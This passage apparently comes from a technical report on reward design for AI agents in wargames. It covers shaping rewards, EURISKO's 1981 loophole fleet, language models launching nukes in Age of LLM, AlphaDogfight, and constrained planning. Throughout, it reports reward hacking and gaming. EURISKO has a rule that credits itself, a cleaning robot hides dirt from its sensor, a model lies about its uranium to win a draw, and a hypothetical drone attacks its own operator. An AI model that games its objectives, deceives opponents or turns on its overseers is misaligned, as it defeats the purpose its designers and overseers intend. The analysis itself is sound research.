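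Under this formula, capturing a castle can raise the potential even when the agent loses many soldiers doing it. Suppose each side has 100 soldiers and one castle, and the agent loses 45 soldiers capturing a second castle. Before scaling, the army component changes by 0.3 × log(55/100) ≈ −0.18 and the castle component by 0.4 × log(2) ≈ 0.28. The potential rises by about 0.10, which gives the agent an immediate incentive to capture the castle. If the enemy then takes that castle, the agent loses the gain in the castle component. If the enemy takes advantage of the agent's smaller army to capture its base, the agent receives the full penalty for losing.

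Training began with imitation of human moves from 16,320 selected games and continued with self-play. Straka and Schmid observed that without the potential-based reward term, the agent soon became reckless. It spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could defend against. With the term, it concentrated on building a material advantage and avoided unnecessary risks.

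They then added one element of training at a time and played 2,000 games between each pair of the resulting agents. The table shows how often the agent in each row won.

| Agent | Against imitation only | Against self-play without shaping | Against self-play with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without shaping | 68.8% | – | 28.1% |
| Self-play with shaping | 73.6% | 71.9% | – |
| Shaping and a pool of past opponents | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

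Shaping made a large difference against the reckless agent, with a win rate of 71.9%, but raised the win rate against the imitation agent by only about 5 percentage points. This suggests that the unshaped agent had a particular weakness that a more patient player could exploit. The final agent also did well against outside opponents, ranking among the top 25 human players over 4,700 games and winning 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest earlier program.

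The change in style is consistent with the theorem that the best policy is the same with or without the potential, because neither agent had reached that policy. The potential gives an agent a rough estimate of who is winning before it has learned to make its own, and this can lead an agent with limited training time to a different part of the game. With enough training, the unshaped agent might have learned to build up its strength too.

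Generals.io suits this method well. The aim of the game is to capture the base, so there is no difference between the final reward and the aim for an agent to exploit. Land and castles also produce soldiers, which makes material advantage a sensible guide. A potential based on land would be a poorer guide in a game where new territory needed garrisons and supplies, although by the theorem it would still leave the final objective unchanged.

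### The Boron reward in Atlatl

The agents in Atlatl train on a reward without this protection. Black and Darken calculate it at each step as

R = max(ΔS, 0) × (current strength / original strength) + B.

ΔS is the change in the game score since the last step, and the strengths are totals for the agent's own side. B is 25 on the step that ends the game and 0 on every other step. Black and Darken intended the formula to balance defeating the enemy and holding cities against preserving the agent's own force.

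Before discounting, rewards equal to the changes in score would add up to the final score, because every loss would cancel an earlier gain. If losses are replaced with zero, the rewards no longer add up to the final score. Suppose a blue force of 600 strength points trades damage with red, 30 points at a time, and each hit occurs in a separate step.

| Event | Change in score | Blue strength afterwards | Training reward |
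|---|---|---|---|
| Blue hits red | +30 | 600 | 30 |
| Red hits blue | −30 | 570 | 0 |
| Blue hits red | +30 | 570 | 28.5 |
| Red hits blue | −30 | 540 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 540 | 58.5 |

Blue has gained nothing in the game but has earned 58.5 points of training reward. It would earn the same reward for the first exchange if red's reply did 60 points of damage, even though the score would have fallen. If a hit and the reply fell within the same step, the net change and the reward would both be zero.

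The reward for cities is distorted in the same way. When red holds the only city, blue's score falls by 24 points per phase, but the training reward never falls below zero. Capturing the city improves blue's score by 48 points per phase, from a loss of 24 to a gain of 24, but raises the training reward by at most 24. An agent trained on this reward therefore has less incentive to retake a lost city than one trained on the game score.

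Losses do have an indirect cost, because they shrink the multiplier on future gains. If blue can expect its score to rise by another 300 points, losing 30 of its original 600 strength points will reduce its future reward by

300 × 30/600 = 15.

The game score would fall by the full 30. As the game goes on and fewer gains remain, damage reduces later rewards by less, and on the last turn it doesn't reduce them at all. A unit that moves next to the enemy on that turn may come under fire, but the formula does not count the resulting drop in score, so the agent has no reason to keep its units out of range.

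Black and Darken found that the 25-point bonus discourages such moves, but the published formula doesn't explain why. An agent receives the same 25 points at the end whether its units are safe or exposed, so the bonus gives it no direct reason to keep them safe. Multiplying the bonus by the surviving share of the force would create only a weak reason, because losing 50 of 600 strength points would reduce the bonus by about 2 points.

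With discounting, a flat end-of-game bonus is worth more the sooner the game ends, and a game can end early if either side loses all its units. At Atlatl's discount factor, a bonus ten steps away is worth only about 12 points. An agent with no prospect of further gains could therefore get more reward by letting the enemy destroy it quickly. It is unknown whether any Atlatl agent learned this, but comparing the length of lost games with and without the bonus would be a simple test.

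There is a reasonable case for ignoring losses, because penalties can teach an untrained agent to avoid combat, as in the TABX battles. The Boron reward lets the agent practise fighting without those penalties. Black and Darken's better agent beat the scripted player's average on small 5-by-5 boards, which suggests that this approach can work.

However, the training reward becomes a poor measure of progress. Because it cannot be negative, a learning curve can rise while the agent is losing badly. On 10-by-10 boards, the same type of agent had an average game score of −620.2, compared with 134.9 for the script. Black and Darken attribute the decline on larger boards to too little training for the number of possible situations, but the experiment does not separate the effect of limited training from that of the reward.

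A potential-based alternative would give the final score as a reward at the end of the game and use the current score as the potential. Gaining 30 and losing 30 would then cancel, and a last-turn loss would count in full. But the agent would also be penalized for every early defeat, so the designer would need some other way to keep it fighting. The agent could first learn to imitate a competent player, as the Generals.io agent did. Sun and Tan's air-combat simulator supports this by supplying the scripted pilot's choice of action at every step.

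### Caution in MiniHedgemony

The rewards discussed so far were meant to help agents learn to win. Wang and Soatto wanted to know whether extra reward terms could give agents a distinct strategic character, such as caution or economy, without changing the rules. They built MiniHedgemony, a much-reduced version of a RAND game about allocating defence resources. An attacker and a defender choose their moves simultaneously for 20 turns. Each has its own objectives and receives 23 numbers that summarise the part of the situation it can see.

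An agent cannot tell from one observation what its opponent has been planning, so the agents used recurrent policies, which carry forward information from earlier turns. Agents without this memory trained unstably. Each side first spent 150 million steps playing against a scripted opponent, since two random players can reinforce each other's bad habits. The sides then trained in a league, where each played against saved earlier versions of the other. Only one side trained at a time while the other stayed fixed, and they swapped roles at intervals. Wang and Soatto also added a penalty for moving too far from a saved policy, because an earlier setup without it had improved, collapsed and only partly recovered.

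The study compared three kinds of reward. The first followed the game's own scoring rules. The loss-averse version penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and the action-cost version penalised unnecessary or expensive actions.

Later versions consistently beat earlier ones under the game's own rules. Wang and Soatto measured strength with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a larger gap means the higher-rated player is more likely to win. The attacker's rating rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defender's from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. Over the stable part of training, the attacker gained 139.7 points per 100 million steps and the defender 76.9, with much more variation. Wang and Soatto suggest that defence is harder to learn because a defender must prepare for several possible attacks, so they gave the defender twice as many training steps. The length of the run is unclear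 because they describe steady improvement over roughly 50 generations but calculate these rates from generation 140 onwards.

The two modified rewards produced passive play. Many games ran out of time, and in some runs both sides learned to protect their scores and avoid costly engagements. Wang and Soatto argue that the game already rewards caution, so a further penalty for losses rewards it again.

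That explanation is plausible, but simple arithmetic offers another that does not depend on the game's existing incentives. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a timeout 0. A player should force a decision when its chance of winning is above 50%, so unless the sides are exactly even, one of them always wants to fight. Now make a loss worth −2 and charge 0.1 for the actions needed to attack. With a chance p of winning, attacking is worthwhile only if

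p − 2(1 − p) − 0.1 > 0,

or p > 70%. If the attacker's chance is anywhere between 30% and 70%, neither side wants a decisive fight. Passive play would then be the correct response to the reward the agents received. Wang and Soatto expected some shift of this kind, since they knew that neither added term was potential-based. They also cite work by Greenberg and colleagues (2022), who argue that writing risk aversion directly into a reward usually makes agents too conservative.

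The experiment can't settle which explanation is right. Wang and Soatto planned to compare the strategies agents learned under each reward, but only for runs in which later versions reliably beat earlier ones. The modified runs failed this stability test, so Wang and Soatto did not make the comparison. They also don't state the size of the penalties, and a milder penalty might have produced careful play instead of paralysis. Their results show that these reward terms disrupted training in this setup, but not what a stable loss-averse strategy would look like.

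The stability test may have excluded agents that had learned to deter each other. Two such agents would produce many timeouts, and their later versions would have little opportunity to beat the earlier ones, so they would fail the test just as two incompetent agents would. A government might welcome a stable standoff, even though it counts as indecisive play in a game about winning. Matching the passive agents against the stronger attackers and defenders from the unmodified run could help distinguish deterrence from incompetence. Passive defenders that had learned deterrence should hold their ground when attacked.

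## Strategies that exploit gaps in the rules

A learning agent can win a simulated war with a plan that would fail in a real one. The objective may be wrong, the simulation may model combat incorrectly, or it may leave out a consequence the plan would have in reality. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

When the objective is wrong, the simulated events are believable but scored badly. An agent might earn points for chasing a stray patrol while the enemy takes the bridge the agent was supposed to hold. The designer has to change the score. When the model of combat is wrong, the simulator produces results that real weapons and crews would not, such as a warship that becomes harder to cripple because it carries useless guns, and the designer has to change the adjudication. When the game omits a consequence of a decision, it is often because the consequence would come after play stops,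 as with last-turn attacks in Atlatl. The designer can extend the game or add a penalty for the missing consequence. Some gaps fit more than one description. Unlimited ammunition, for example, is both a bad model of a gun and an omitted supply problem.

### Why more search finds more errors

Let J(π) be what a policy would achieve in a real war, and let e(π) be the simulation's total error for that policy. The simulated score is then

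S(π) = J(π) + e(π).

Training selects for a high S, which can come from raising either part. The agent receives only the total, so points gained from a flaw in the damage table count the same as points gained from sound tactics.

Suppose a planner compares plans that all have a true value of 50 points, and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 plans will score about 65 on average, the best of 1,000 about 82 and the best of a million about 99. A faster computer would let the planner compare more plans and report a much higher score, but the chosen plan would still be worth 50.

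Real plans differ in quality, so a longer search usually finds better ones too. If true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_J and σ_e, then errors account on average for this share of the winning plan's lead over a typical plan:

σ_e² / (σ_J² + σ_e²).

With σ_J = 20 and σ_e = 10, one-fifth of the lead is overestimate. More search increases the lead but doesn't change this share, so the overestimate grows in proportion. Loopholes can be worse, because a single rare one may be enough to win the game. A weak search will probably miss it, but a strong one may find it and rely on it alone.

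### EURISKO's 1981 fleet

The best-documented example predates modern reinforcement learning. In 1981, the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame of space battles, with a fleet designed largely by his program EURISKO. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships, and more than 100 pages of rules set out the trade-offs between armour, engines, weapons and fuel. Lenat (1983) calls most of the battles "tactically trivial", because the designs of the two fleets decided the result.

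EURISKO altered a fleet, simulated a battle and compared the winner with the loser. It turned the differences into design rules that guided the next alteration. It started with about 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had calculated that this kind of fleet was the best possible. EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Lenat checked the results after every 12 hours or so of computing time, removed bad rules and rewarded good ones, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

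The final fleet had 96 ships. collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, lists 75 of them as identical missile ships, which were slow, heavily armoured and built into hollowed-out asteroids. Lenat describes a typical tournament battle:

| Exchanges of fire | Enemy ships left | EURISKO's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

In the first exchange, each enemy ship sank about 14 times as many ships as each EURISKO ship did. But EURISKO had 4.8 times as many ships, and under Lanchester's square law that advantage counts as 4.8², or about 23. A larger fleet of weaker ships can win a real battle too, provided all the ships can fire.

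Other parts of the design worked only because of how the authors had written the rules. Most of the ships carried a single laser, which was useless as a weapon but absorbed hits that would otherwise have damaged something important. A hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Lenat says that EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit did no harm. (The published list gives the main missile ship a crew of 131, so he may have had another design in mind.)

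The strangest ship was a tiny "lifeboat", so agile that ordinary warships could not hit it. If EURISKO's side was losing, it could leave the lifeboat alone in the front line, withdraw everything else for repairs and then start the battle again. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who also had slow, heavily armoured ships, the opponent surrendered.

That opponent's fleet matters for judging the result because a rival entrant had arrived at much the same design without EURISKO. The title was also less significant than later retellings suggest. According to *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, there were three national tournaments that year, each with its own winner, and no play-off.

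EURISKO also had a wrong objective inside its own software. The program scored the worth of each of its ideas, and Johnson reports that one new rule's score kept rising although the rule did nothing useful. The rule looked for the most highly rated ideas and entered its own name as their creator.

### What the tournament left out

The organisers restored the winner's fleet to full strength before each new round. In the typical battle above, EURISKO's side lost 50 ships. If all 50 were main missile ships and everyone aboard died, 6,550 people were killed, and their deaths did not affect the result.

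The survivors would probably have lost a second battle. The remaining 46 ships would outnumber 20 fresh ones by 2.3 to 1, and the square of that ratio is about 5, well short of the 14 needed to make up for their weaker fire. A tournament of two battles without repairs would therefore have favoured a different fleet.

The rules also left out supply. In *HG Starships*, a 1995 discussion among players, Munn, Clark and colleagues note that none of the ships could travel to another star system without external fuel tanks. An enemy could have shot off the tanks, withdrawn and waited about 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel, but this didn't matter because the game ended with the battle. Missiles were also free, weightless and unlimited, which Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, called the game's greatest problem.

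Housman, whose draft is in archived Stanford computer files from February 1982, ran tournament games. He reported that some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. He proposed limiting missiles, abolishing repairs, giving every weapon some chance of hitting any ship, and, when deciding the winner, counting only ships that could still leave the system.

The draft also scored losses. Each side's score was the value of its destroyed, abandoned and damaged equipment divided by the cost of its original fleet, and the side with the lower percentage won. Each crew member lost on a ship that still worked added a million credits to the losses, so losing all 131 people on a main missile ship added about 1% of the ship's cost. The crew of a destroyed ship added nothing. A designer who optimised for this score would have had little reason to protect the crew.

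### The 1982 win and the scuttled ships

Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules for 1982 only a week or so before the tournament. The new rules banned repairs, which made the lifeboat almost worthless. EURISKO still had general lessons from the previous year, including a preference for nearly extreme designs. Its new fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour, and it won again. Lenat did not return in 1983, because the organisers had said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won.

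The best-known story about the 1982 fleet is that its damaged ships sank themselves. In a companion paper from 1983, Lenat wrote that the new rules had created more loopholes than they closed, and that one of them involved a damaged ship firing on itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility. He retold the story to Malcolm Gladwell for a 2009 *New Yorker* article, excerpted in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*. His memory was not entirely reliable by then, since he described the 1981 ships as having "absolutely no defense", while his 1983 paper says they were heavily armoured.

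The game's published rules don't explain the tactic. One contributor to *Eurisko and TCS*, a thread started by a player called Pete, accepted that the fleet scuttled ships but knew of no rule that covered it. He or she concluded that the tournament must have had special rules or that a referee had improvised. Pete also suspected a referee's decision on the day. He couldn't find a list of the 1982 fleet, and *Note to Self* didn't find one either. Housman's draft suggests one way the tactic could have worked. It let players abandon a damaged ship, and a comment in the file proposes calculating fleet agility only from ships still in the fighting area. Abandoning a ship would then have had the same effect as sinking it, though the loss score would have included the ship's full price. The 1983 paper is good evidence that Lenat and EURISKO found the tactic, but it doesn't report that any ship used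 it in a tournament battle.

### Telling a discovery about war from one about the rules

Lenat concluded that EURISKO had found "unrealistic loopholes" and little that would apply to real naval design. The two fleets support this conclusion, since slow ships with heavy armour were best one summer and fast ships with no armour were best the next, although only the rules had changed.

A researcher can run the same kind of test deliberately by finding the rule a plan depends on, replacing it with an equally plausible one and playing again. If a hit on the crew killed a tenth of it, for example, having 101 people aboard would bring no special benefit. With that change, 96 ships would still have an advantage over 20, but they might lose it on a map where only a few ships could fire at once. The researcher can look for omitted consequences by making the survivors fight again, and can check the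 objective by asking people who know the operation's purpose to watch a finished game without seeing the score and say which side succeeded.

A plan that passes these tests may still be wrong, since several simulators can share the same mistake. If a researcher can explain why a plan works only by citing a number from the rulebook, there is good reason to suspect that the rule is unrealistic.

### Nuclear launches in Age of LLM

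Language-model agents can exploit a game's rules without training on the game, because they can read the rules. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 two-player matches on a small map. Players had to destroy the enemy's base with either tanks or a nuclear bomb. To launch the bomb, a player needed 25 units of uranium and a finished silo, and had to know where the enemy's base was. A win by either method earned 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0. If both players launched in the same turn, both got 0.

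Ricci changed the rules several times, so the best estimate of how matches are decided comes from the 36 played under largely consistent rules. Nuclear launches decided 28 of them, or 78%. Tanks decided four, accepted ultimatums decided three, and a peace agreement decided one. The nuclear share across all 54 matches was 85%, but the early versions gave each base twice as many hit points, which made tanks less effective.

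In every nuclear win, only the winner had launched. Launches were secret and took effect at the end of the turn, so the loser had no warning and no chance to respond. Only two of the matches had a warning signal, and it never went off. Ricci first interpreted the one-sided launches as a "failure of deterrence", meaning that fear of retaliation had not restrained the players, but later withdrew that interpretation.

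The scoring also gives players no reason to hold back. Suppose a player has a bomb ready, the opponent will launch this turn with probability q, and playing on would be worth V points on average. Ignoring any pending offer, launching is worth 3(1 − q) and waiting is worth V(1 − q). No result is worth more than 3 points, so V cannot be greater than 3 and launching is never worse than waiting. A successful launch ends the match with no penalty for the winner, whereas a real government would have to consider surviving enemy missiles, fallout and the reaction of other states.

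The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether these models would use nuclear weapons in a crisis with realistic consequences. The instructions also named destroying the enemy base as the goal and listed a nuclear launch first among the ways to win. The scoring in Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises, where players compete over a balance of territory, needs the same scrutiny.

Threats could work when the other player heard them in time. In the one match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have 25 units of uranium when it had 24, and GLM 5.2, which had 11, accepted a draw. Ceasefires were less attractive because they stopped tank attacks for three turns but still let a player launch by using 6 extra units of uranium. Players accepted 3 of the 46 ceasefires offered.

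Ricci suggests repeating the matches with a working warning signal, to see whether players launch in response. Giving a nuclear win 1 point instead of 3 would also be useful. If the share of launches then fell sharply, the 3-point score would explain many of the original launches.

### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

In 2019 and 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, which tested agents in simulated close-range fights between F-16s. In the final event, an agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5 to 0. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account of the event from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran it. Heron's agent had beaten its software rivals with aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. Against Banger, it won quickly at the merge, when two fighters first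 meet and pass. Banger got past the early merges only in the last fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the agent's plane of flight, but still lost.

Part of the agent's accuracy came from an unrealistic model of combat. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had perfect information about the fight, while a real aircraft's sensors have delays and errors. The simulation also left out the risk that two pilots who fly straight at each other may collide and die. Unlike the agent, Banger had learned to fight under US Air Force rules for practice fights. *Air Force Magazine* reported in August 2020 that these rules tell pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and limit the angles from which they may fire their guns.

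The tactic could still be useful in a war. The Air Force wrote the rules to keep pilots alive in training, and a wartime commander might accept the risk of collision, especially with an uncrewed aircraft. Adding delays and errors to the agent's information would show how much the tactic depends on perfect aim.

AI agents later flew a real aircraft under safety limits. In April 2024, DARPA announced that agents had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed F-16 in 2023, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A ready to take over. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. Over 21 test flights, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DARPA did not say who won, so the announcement gives no evidence on whether Heron's frontal attacks would work in a real aircraft.

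### The drone that did not kill its operator

An often-repeated military example of reward hacking never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator for refusing permission to strike. When it lost points for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. *The Guardian* reported in June 2023 that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment.

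The story describes a possible wrong objective, but it also depends on odd rules. The simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as targets, let the drone fire on them without permission, and treat silence as approval for later strikes. If every strike needed explicit approval, killing the operator would end the drone's chances of scoring. A designer could prevent this version of the failure by changing that one rule, without changing the reward.

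### When a loophole is useful

Lenat's goal was to win the tournament, so he did not regard the loopholes as a failure. He thought the unrealistic rules helped EURISKO, since human players were using ideas from real warfare and had not explored the stranger designs. A program like this is useful for testing a ruleset. Housman's draft addresses the unhittable ship, the spare weapons that absorbed damage and the rapid repairs, all of which EURISKO's fleet had used.

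Publishing an exploit also lets other people respond to it. One player in the 1995 discussion believed that the winning designs had never appeared in print. He or she argued that leaving them unpublished was a disservice, because rivals could otherwise have studied them and built a fleet to beat them.

Exploits can also be informative about real conflict, because governments look for gaps in rules too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number of battleships but not the number of cruisers, which it capped at 10,000 tons each, and the major navies responded by building cruisers of that size. An agent that found this strategy in a simulation of the treaty would have correctly predicted what the navies did. Similarly, if an agent playing the enemy in a test of a war plan wins by attacking fuel convoys that the planners forgot to protect, it has found a weakness in the plan, provided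 that a real enemy could reach the convoys.

Using agents as testers takes time because each repair to the rules can open new gaps, as Lenat found in 1982. The people running the test also have to report how the agent won. A procurement office told only that 96 cheap ships had beaten 20 expensive ones might buy the cheap ships without knowing that the tournament replaced all losses after every battle.

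## Encoding political aims in a reward function

A government that goes to war usually wants to reach a particular settlement without suffering losses it cannot bear or starting a wider war. To train an agent to pursue this aim, a designer has to split it into parts that a simulator can record, then decide how to combine them.

In an invented limited war, red has occupied a border district that belongs to blue. Blue's government wants it back, but red has a powerful ally that might join the fighting. The table shows one way to make blue's aim measurable.

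| Part of the aim | Government's instruction | What the simulator records | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired end state | Red leaves the district | Whether red has agreed to withdraw when the game ends | Whether red keeps its word |
| Acceptable cost | Keep the army largely intact | Share of blue's force lost | Civilian deaths, lost trade |
| Forbidden acts | Never attack the ally's ships | Orders to fire on those ships | Manoeuvres that provoke the ally |
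| Escalation risk | Keep the ally out | Whether the ally enters the war | Escalation after the game ends |
| Condition for stopping | Accept a withdrawal offer | Turns of fighting after an offer | Whether the offer was sincere |

The simulator needs an ally that can decide to fight and a way for the two sides to make an agreement, both of which Atlatl lacks.

### A price for escalation

The simplest method is a weighted sum. At the end of each game, blue's agent receives

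U = S − cL − λE.

S is 1 if red has agreed to withdraw and 0 otherwise, L is the share of blue's force lost, and E is 1 if the ally has entered the war and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the weights c and λ. Over many games, the averages of S and E approach the probabilities of success and escalation.

Blue's staff has three plans. In P, blue cuts off the occupying troops by advancing into red's own territory. In Q, it attacks only inside the district, and in R, it combines a blockade with negotiation. If blue's losses are the same in all three, only success and escalation affect the ranking.

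| Plan | Success | Escalation | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.675 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| R | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

P and Q tie when 0.90 − 0.30λ = 0.70 − 0.05λ, which gives λ = 0.8. Q and R tie at λ = 4. P is therefore best when λ is below 0.8, Q when it is between 0.8 and 4, and R when it is above 4. A designer who sets λ = 2 treats one percentage point of escalation risk as equal to two points of success.

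Most ministers could not name a value for λ, but they could compare the plans. Choosing Q over P gives up 20 points of success to avoid 25 points of escalation risk. Choosing R over Q gives up another 20 points of success to avoid the remaining 5 points of risk.

The definition of success can matter as much as the weight. P's two probabilities add up to 1.2, so red agrees to withdraw and the ally also joins the war in at least 20% of games. The formula counts those games as successes, with a deduction. If the government counted a withdrawal only when the ally stayed out, P would succeed between 60% and 70% of the time and Q between 65% and 70%. P would lose most of its advantage over Q, even with λ set to zero.

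None of the three plans is better than another on both counts, so all three lie on the Pareto frontier, which *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) defines as the set of trade-offs where improving one objective necessarily worsens another. A weighted sum can miss part of this frontier. For example, a fourth plan, T, with a 58% chance of success and a 3% chance of escalation would beat R only if λ is below about 2.7 and Q only if λ is above 6, so no weight would select it. Yet a government that refused any plan with more than a 4% risk of escalation would want T. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) acknowledges that linear weights have limitations, but says they are ubiquitous because they are simple to compute and easy to interpret.

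### Strict priorities

Blue's government might reject any trade-off between the district and a wider war. The designer can then rank plans by escalation risk alone and use success only to break ties. This selects R from the original three plans, whereas ranking by success first selects P.

Under a strict order, a tiny difference in a higher-ranked aim outweighs any difference in a lower-ranked one. If R carried a 0.1% risk of escalation and doing nothing carried none, the agent should give up the district. The agent also has to estimate those risks from simulated games. A plan with a true risk of 0.1% has about a 37% chance of showing no escalation in 1,000 games, so luck could decide which plan ranks first.

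The designer can relax the priority order by treating all escalation risks up to, say, 10% as equally acceptable, which turns the order into a cap on risk. Q and R then tie on escalation, and Q ranks higher because it does better on success.

### Caps and multipliers

A cap separates what the agent should maximise from what it must keep within bounds:

maximise J_success(π) subject to J_escalation(π) ≤ d.

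Here J_success and J_escalation are the probabilities of success and escalation under policy π, and d is the cap. Many learning algorithms handle the cap by moving it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

L(π, λ) = J_success(π) − λ(J_escalation(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

This resembles the weighted sum, but training now sets the weight. After each batch of games, the algorithm updates it:

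new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured escalation rate − d)),

where η controls the size of the change. Too much escalation raises the price of escalation, and a rate below the cap lowers it.

With a cap of 0.10, Q is the best of the three plans, since P exceeds the cap and R succeeds less often. But training may not settle on Q. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.1, and the agent always switches at once to the plan with the highest value. It begins with P, whose escalation rate is 0.20 above the cap, so each update adds 0.02 to λ. Once λ passes 0.8, the agent switches to Q, whose rate is 0.05 below the cap, so each update subtracts 0.005. λ soon drops below 0.8 and the agent returns to P. Over time, it uses P for about one update in five.

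That cycle is close to the best answer to the problem as written. An agent that chooses P at random 20% of the time and Q otherwise has an escalation risk of

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

and a chance of success of

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.74.

The mixture meets the cap exactly and succeeds 4 percentage points more often than Q.

### What a government means by a limit

A cabinet that had agreed to run at most a 10% risk of a wider war would probably object if its software chose a plan at random and selected P, which carries a 30% risk. Ministers approve a plan after they know which one was selected, and they face this crisis only once, so there are no four safer crises to bring the average down. The mixture can be defended on the grounds that the risk before the random choice is 10%, and that a war would be equally bad however the plan was chosen. An average limit makes more sense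 for a navy that carries out hundreds of similar interceptions a year.

The average also depends on which scenarios the designer includes. If nine out of ten training scenarios carried no risk of escalation, an agent could make escalation certain in the tenth and still meet a 10% cap. Adding harmless scenarios would loosen the limit on the dangerous ones, even if d stayed the same.

In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) work through a similar problem, in which a planner faces two equally likely situations, A and B, and may break a safety limit at most 5% of the time. A risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 and breaks the limit 60% of the time in both situations. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and never breaks the limit in A, but breaks it 10% of the time in B. Standing down earns 0.3 and never breaks the limit.

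| Rule | Choice in A | Choice in B | Average reward | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| 5% on average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| 5% in each situation | Cautious | Stand down | 0.55 | 0% |

They then tested the difference in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame. Each agent could stand down or produce a complete plan for an air strike, including routes, weapons, decoys and the conditions for pressing the attack. Crewed aircraft had to return with fuel in reserve and stay out of closed airspace. Every method was trained on 8,000 simulated missions, then tested on 200 new missions in each of five scenarios.

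The agent trained without constraints earned the highest reward but broke a limit in 44% of its test missions. One method that constrained the average could meet its budget yet break the limits in a single scenario almost four times as often as allowed. Bagci and colleagues' method learns to predict each plan's risk and lets the agent choose only among plans that pass a calibrated threshold. Its estimated violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario, and its reward matched that of the best constrained alternative.

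Stricter limits make learning harder because the agent doesn't know the risks in advance. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan's risk is no more than 5%. An agent that avoids every doubtful plan never completes those trials. It stands down everywhere, earns a reward of 0.3 and commits no violations. We cannot tell from its violations alone whether it failed to find an acceptable plan or whether none existed. None of the methods made the agent explore reliably enough to solve this problem.

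Showing that a plan meets Blue's 10% cap would take only 29 trials without an escalation. But a plan with Q's true risk of 5% would pass this test only about 23% of the time, so the designer would need more games and a test that tolerates a few escalations. Simulated games are easy to run, but their estimates are only as accurate as the designer's rule for when the ally enters the war.

### Forbidden acts and stopping

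A designer can enforce some limits without estimating probabilities. If blue's government forbids attacks on the ally's ships, the designer can delete those orders from the list of legal actions, so the agent cannot choose them whatever the reward. This works when the simulator can recognise the forbidden act at the moment the agent chooses it. The simulator can easily recognise an order to fire on a ship, but it cannot so easily recognise a series of manoeuvres that frightens the ship's captain into firing first.

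The alternative is to penalise the act. Osei tried this on the cleaning robot that had learned to hide dirt from its sensor. The new training reward subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt and another 2 if it finished while still carrying some. In the final test, the robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units, up from none. It ended the test holding a third unit, so it still got some sensor credit for dirt it hadn't delivered.

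Besides adding the penalty, the new version drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot drifted back towards its old behaviour despite the penalty. An agent may need demonstrations of the permitted way to do a job as well as a penalty for the forbidden one.

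Osei also proved that, in this small world,

sensor gain = dirt delivered + number of violations.

If the software capped each episode at K violations, deliveries could fall short of the sensor gain by at most K in every episode, not just on average. Osei didn't train an agent under this hard cap. The proof works because a unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view can only be covered, delivered or still held by the robot. Nobody can write a similarly complete list of the ways to win a district while defeating the government's purpose.

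For an agent to stop fighting, it needs a legal action that does so and a reward function that favors taking it. Suppose red offers to leave the district and the offer stays open. Another turn of fighting would give blue's agent a territory bonus of 0.05 and carry a 1% risk of escalation, penalized at λ = 2. Refusing the offer therefore gains the agent an expected 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 per turn, so it keeps fighting after it has achieved its aim. Without the bonus, each extra turn lowers its expected reward by 0.02, and the agent should accept at once.

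### Different aims for each side

Researchers often make one player's reward the negative of the other's, which suits a game that one side wins and the other loses. If red's reward were the negative of blue's here, then at λ = 4 red would gain 4 points if its ally entered the war and lose only 1 by giving up the district. Red would seek a wider war only because blue is penalized for one, even if that war would ruin red too.

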